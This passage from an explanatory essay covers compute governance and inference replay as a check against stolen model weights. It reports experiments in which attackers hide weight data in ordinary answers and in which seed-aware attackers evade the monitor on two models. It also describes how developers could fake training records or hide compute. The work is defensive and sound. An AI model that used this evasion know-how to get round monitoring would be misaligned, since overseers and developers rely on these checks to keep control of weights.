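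The commentary concedes that computing power comes closest to uranium, since one company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips on machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have moved chips into China despite export controls, Chinese companies may eventually make comparable ones, and better algorithms reduce how many chips a developer needs. Later news has mostly supported the point about smuggling. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the head of the largest AI chip designer now believes that computers containing its chips are being smuggled.

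According to the commentary, even one old warhead also transforms a country's position, whereas a somewhat better model is only somewhat more useful. No particular amount of compute therefore separates a harmless programme from a dangerous one, which makes it harder to agree on an AI equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that some steps on the way to a bomb, such as enriching uranium to weapons grade, have no peaceful purpose, so inspectors know what to look for. By contrast, the same AI model might help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist make a toxin. An accurate log entry for a training run wouldn't show which use was intended. They also note that moving reactors, fuel and scientists across a border is fairly easy to notice, while very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly.

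Yet Klyman and Piliero accept that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs, and they describe compute as one aspect of AI that governments can control. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI's inputs. Datasets and algorithms take up hardly any space, skilled staff can do other work, and electricity and water have many other uses. High-end chips are fairly specialised and take up a lot of space in bulk, so a verifier can account for them with less intrusion into unrelated activities.

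Both critiques are mainly about stopping AI from spreading. A compute-usage log only has to show what a known set of chips did, and those chips can still be counted. The critics' point about copying is a much stronger objection to keeping an inventory of weights, and it also applies to rules about models that are already public. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by December 2026 the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones. A perfect weight-access log at a leading developer would do little about a capability that anyone could download three months or so later.

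Progress in algorithms makes even the count of chips less informative, though no less accurate. If a given model came to need a tenth as much computing, the fictional developer's 2 million unexplained chip-hours a month would be enough for ten times as many such models.

### How replay works

A log of file copies also doesn't show what a server does with the weights after loading them. The server has to send answers to customers, so the developer can't block all outgoing data. An attacker who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in answers that read normally. Replay can detect this by rerunning requests and checking whether the server gave the answers it should have given. An outside verifier could use the same check to test a developer's declarations, so replay is the closest thing so far to evidence that serves both internal security and outside verification.

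It depends on how a language model picks its words. At each step the model gives every possible token a score. In one common method, the server adds a random number to each score and sends the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value from which a program generates the same random-looking sequence every time. With made-up figures, one step might look like this:

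```
token      score    random number    total
larger     4.10     0.62             4.72
bigger     3.95     0.76             4.71
wider      3.20     0.31             3.51
```

The server should send "larger". Anyone with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed can redo the sum and get the same winner. A check then runs as follows:

1. The server's prompts, seeds and answers go into a log that the server can't alter, along with the model version and settings.
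2. A separate, trusted machine picks some of the answers at random, so that the server can't predict which ones.
3. The machine feeds each prompt and its logged answer through its own copy of the model and works out which token should have come next at every position.
4. It compares these tokens with the ones the server sent.
5. The security team investigates if there are too many mismatches, or mismatches of an odd kind.

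The trusted machine reads the logged answer instead of writing its own, because two answers that differ in one word soon have little in common. Reading is also three to five times faster, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), because the machine can process all the positions at once. In the paper's tests, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

### Why honest runs differ

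The remaining mismatches arise even without tampering. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the sum back to 1.00, and the same happens when it adds another 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.01. A chip does a huge number of such additions for every token, in an order that can depend on its design, its software and how busy it is.

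This usually doesn't change the answer. But in the example, "larger" leads by only 0.01, so if rounding raised the score of "bigger" by 0.02, the second run would pick "bigger". Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with the random numbers switched off and produced 80 different texts.

Baker and colleagues list six sources of variation and a way to remove each:

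| Source of variation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The server picks tokens partly at random | Record the seed and use it again |
| Some models send tokens to different internal "experts", and the choice can depend on other customers' requests | Replay the whole batch of requests together |
| Rounding depends on the order of additions | Calculate with whole numbers, or use hardware and software that fix the order |
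| A sum becomes too large for its number format | Handle the excess in a way that doesn't depend on the order |
| The two machines follow different rounding rules | Agree on one rule |
| A chip makes a mistake, for example because of a cosmic ray | Repeat the calculation |

Exact replay of inference is reportedly feasible, but the methods that make it possible have drawbacks. To replay a whole batch, the developer would have to keep every request in it, including prompts it had promised customers it would delete. Fixing the order of additions can slow the service. Rinberg and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments applied replay to model theft, put the overhead of one such method at about 60 percent. Most operators would probably accept some mismatches and measure how many to expect.

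They would need to measure this separately for each kind of hardware. Karvonen and colleagues altered how two models ran. With a small Llama model, their test detected every alteration within a few thousand tokens, even when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. With a Qwen model, honest runs on A100 and H200 chips differed so much that the test could hardly distinguish a slight change in the randomness setting from the difference between chips. When both sides used H200s, the test worked about as well as on the Llama model.

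### Looking for stolen weights in ordinary answers

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They generated up to 500 tokens for each of 500 prompts from real conversations and calculated the most information any attacker could send without failing the check. The server can send at most one bit at a position where the verifier would accept two tokens, and nothing where it would accept only one.

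On the largest Qwen model, this limit was less than 0.5 percent of what the tokens could carry in theory. A service that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day could in principle leak a 1-terabyte model in a day. With the limit below 0.5 percent, it would leak less than 5 gigabytes a day, so stealing the model would take more than 200 days. Stealing the 1.9-terabyte larch-0.8 would take more than a year.

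The comparison overstates how much replay would slow an attacker. To leak a terabyte in a day, the server would have to replace all its answers with stolen data, and that gibberish would be easy to notice without replay. A realistic attacker would already be much slower, so replay would slow the leak by less than a factor of 200. However, the limit assumes a very well-informed attacker, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to fall well below it.

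Rinberg and colleagues put the false-positive rate below 0.01 percent of tokens. At one false flag per 10,000 tokens, an honest answer of 300 tokens would have about a 3 percent chance of containing one. The rate also excludes a milder category of "suspicious" tokens, which could include up to another 0.5 percent of honest tokens. They left each operator to decide how many flags should trigger an alarm.

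Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, took up that question in October 2026. They first tried raising an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classed as dangerous. In simulated streams of 250 honest answers, this produced a false alarm at least 98 percent of the time. That is roughly what the arithmetic predicts, since 250 of their answers contained between 52,000 and 112,000 tokens. (Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended this alarm rule.)

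Counting mismatches wouldn't work either, because on one model 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore looked at the gap between the two top-ranked tokens. When the gap was tiny, as between "larger" and "bigger", 10 to 40 percent of honest tokens mismatched. At the widest gaps, fewer than 0.1 percent did, so rounding is a much less likely explanation for a mismatch there.

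The monitor combines this evidence over many answers. Suppose that 10 percent of honest answers contain a mismatch with a gap above a certain size. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and might multiply it by 4.6 after each answer with such a mismatch and by 0.6 after each answer without one. On honest traffic the average factor is 1 (0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6), so the score does not tend to grow. If a compromised server produced these mismatches in half its answers, the score would pass 200 after about ten answers. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different size of gap, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent however long it runs, as long as the prompts, hardware and software stay as they were when the operator calibrated it.

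Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against two kinds of simulated attacker. One couldn't see the seed and so didn't know which token the verifier would expect. The other could see it, and interfered only where the leading tokens were nearly tied. The last two columns give the share of attacks that the monitor caught within 250 answers:

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatched | Honest answers with a mismatch | Attacker without the seed | Attacker with the seed, at the highest rate tested |
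|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 100% | 0% |

The monitor usually needed 6 to 14 answers to catch the attacker without the seed, and it raised no false alarms. Its results against the better-informed attacker varied with the model. The two models on which it failed had the most honest mismatches, which made the attack harder to detect. Both are mixture-of-experts models, but an experiment with only four models can't show that this design is the cause.

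The test conditions were also easier than those of a real service. The server handled one request at a time, and the researchers built all the streams for each model by resampling 250 answers. A busy service would probably show more variation even without an attack. The simulated attackers had an advantage too, because their accomplice could see the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't reveal.

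Even the attacks that escaped detection leaked data slowly, so replay protects the bulk of the weights far better than it protects small secrets. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the fastest of these attacks leaked about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, if each token is about four bytes, a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take five and a half years to leak larch-0.8. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in only about 30 answers.

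Checking also takes little compute, because a small random sample of answers is enough to catch steady leaking. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one GPU could check the work of about 200,000.

### When the developer is the suspect

In these experiments the developer suspects one of its own servers and trusts nearly everything else. An outside verifier has to treat the developer's log, software and staff as suspect too, so almost every part of the check changes hands:

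| | Developer checks its server | Outsider checks the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted machine | The developer's own, kept apart from the server | One that both sides have secured |
| Weights | The developer already has them | They must reach the machine without reaching the verifier |
| Record of answers | A log that the server can't edit | Commitments made before the verifier chooses its sample |
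| Choice of seed | Out of the attacker's control | Out of the developer's control |
| Normal mismatches | Measured before any break-in | Measured on hardware that the verifier trusts |
| Result | Every detail | As little as possible, perhaps pass or fail |

A trusted cluster can meet the requirements for the machine and the weights. The verifier also needs evidence that the logged answers are the ones that left the building, which a tap at the boundary could supply. To limit mismatches that occur even when the developer is honest, the cluster should use the same type of chip and the same software as the developer's servers, so the developer has to hand over its code as well. An older or different chip would produce more of these mismatches and make cheating easier to hide.

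A developer could declare that it served customers with the full larch-0.8, but actually use a compressed version that needs fewer chips and put the saved chip-hours toward a hidden job. Karvonen and colleagues' test could help a verifier detect this. It distinguished models compressed to four bits per weight from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Developers have a commercial reason to run the same test, because bugs in their service can make answers worse. Anthropic once took weeks to discover such a bug.

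Karvonen and colleagues also compared compressed records of the model's internal calculations, which exposed the same change within two tokens. But such a record shows only that the model could have processed a text, not that the model wrote it. A dishonest operator could produce the text some other way and then run it through the model to get a perfect record, so a verifier would still need to check the tokens against the seed.

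A successful replay shows that a particular set of weights produced an answer. To check where the weights came from, the verifier has to replay training. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning the training between randomly chosen saved versions of the model, as in *SciCheck*. A dishonest developer might prepare a false history, for instance with a "training" program that copies in finished weights instead of learning them. To make this harder, the verifier can require a random starting point and a random order for the data. It can also test whether each saved version has memorized data it was just trained on, as models normally do.

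Few experiments have tested these checks. Random ordering also doesn't work well when the model generates its own data during training. The verifier has to inspect the program itself, too. Baker and colleagues think this is easier than searching for every possible hidden function, because the program only has to behave properly on the declared inputs.

A correct result also does not show how much computing the developer needed to produce it. The developer could list the same job twice, or pad a program with calculations that it never carried out, and attribute the extra chip-hours to declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicates and unused calculations, and they expect the unused calculations to be harder to find. A security team has no reason to look for these, since a thief gains nothing by overstating the size of a job.

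A failed replay also has different consequences for the security team and an outside verifier. The security team can take the server offline and examine it the same day. Baker and colleagues suggest that an outside verifier first request clarification, then test more samples from the suspect site, and only then ask for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some of its clusters during the investigation, which might cost an innocent developer a great deal.

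### Thefts that replay misses

Replay covers only what a server sends in its logged answers, so it would miss eval-19's copy, weights taken from a backup, or a drive that an employee carried out. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude signals hidden in the timing of answers. These signals would leave every token correct. The weight-access log might record access to the backup, and guards might find the drive, but the developer would need separate defences against timing signals.

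A customer who trains a rival model on the answers would also pass the check, though limits on each customer's use might slow this down. If a thief already has a copy of larch-0.8 and runs it on other machines, its answers never enter the developer's log, so the check cannot replay them. The developer or the verifier would then have to find the chips running the copy.
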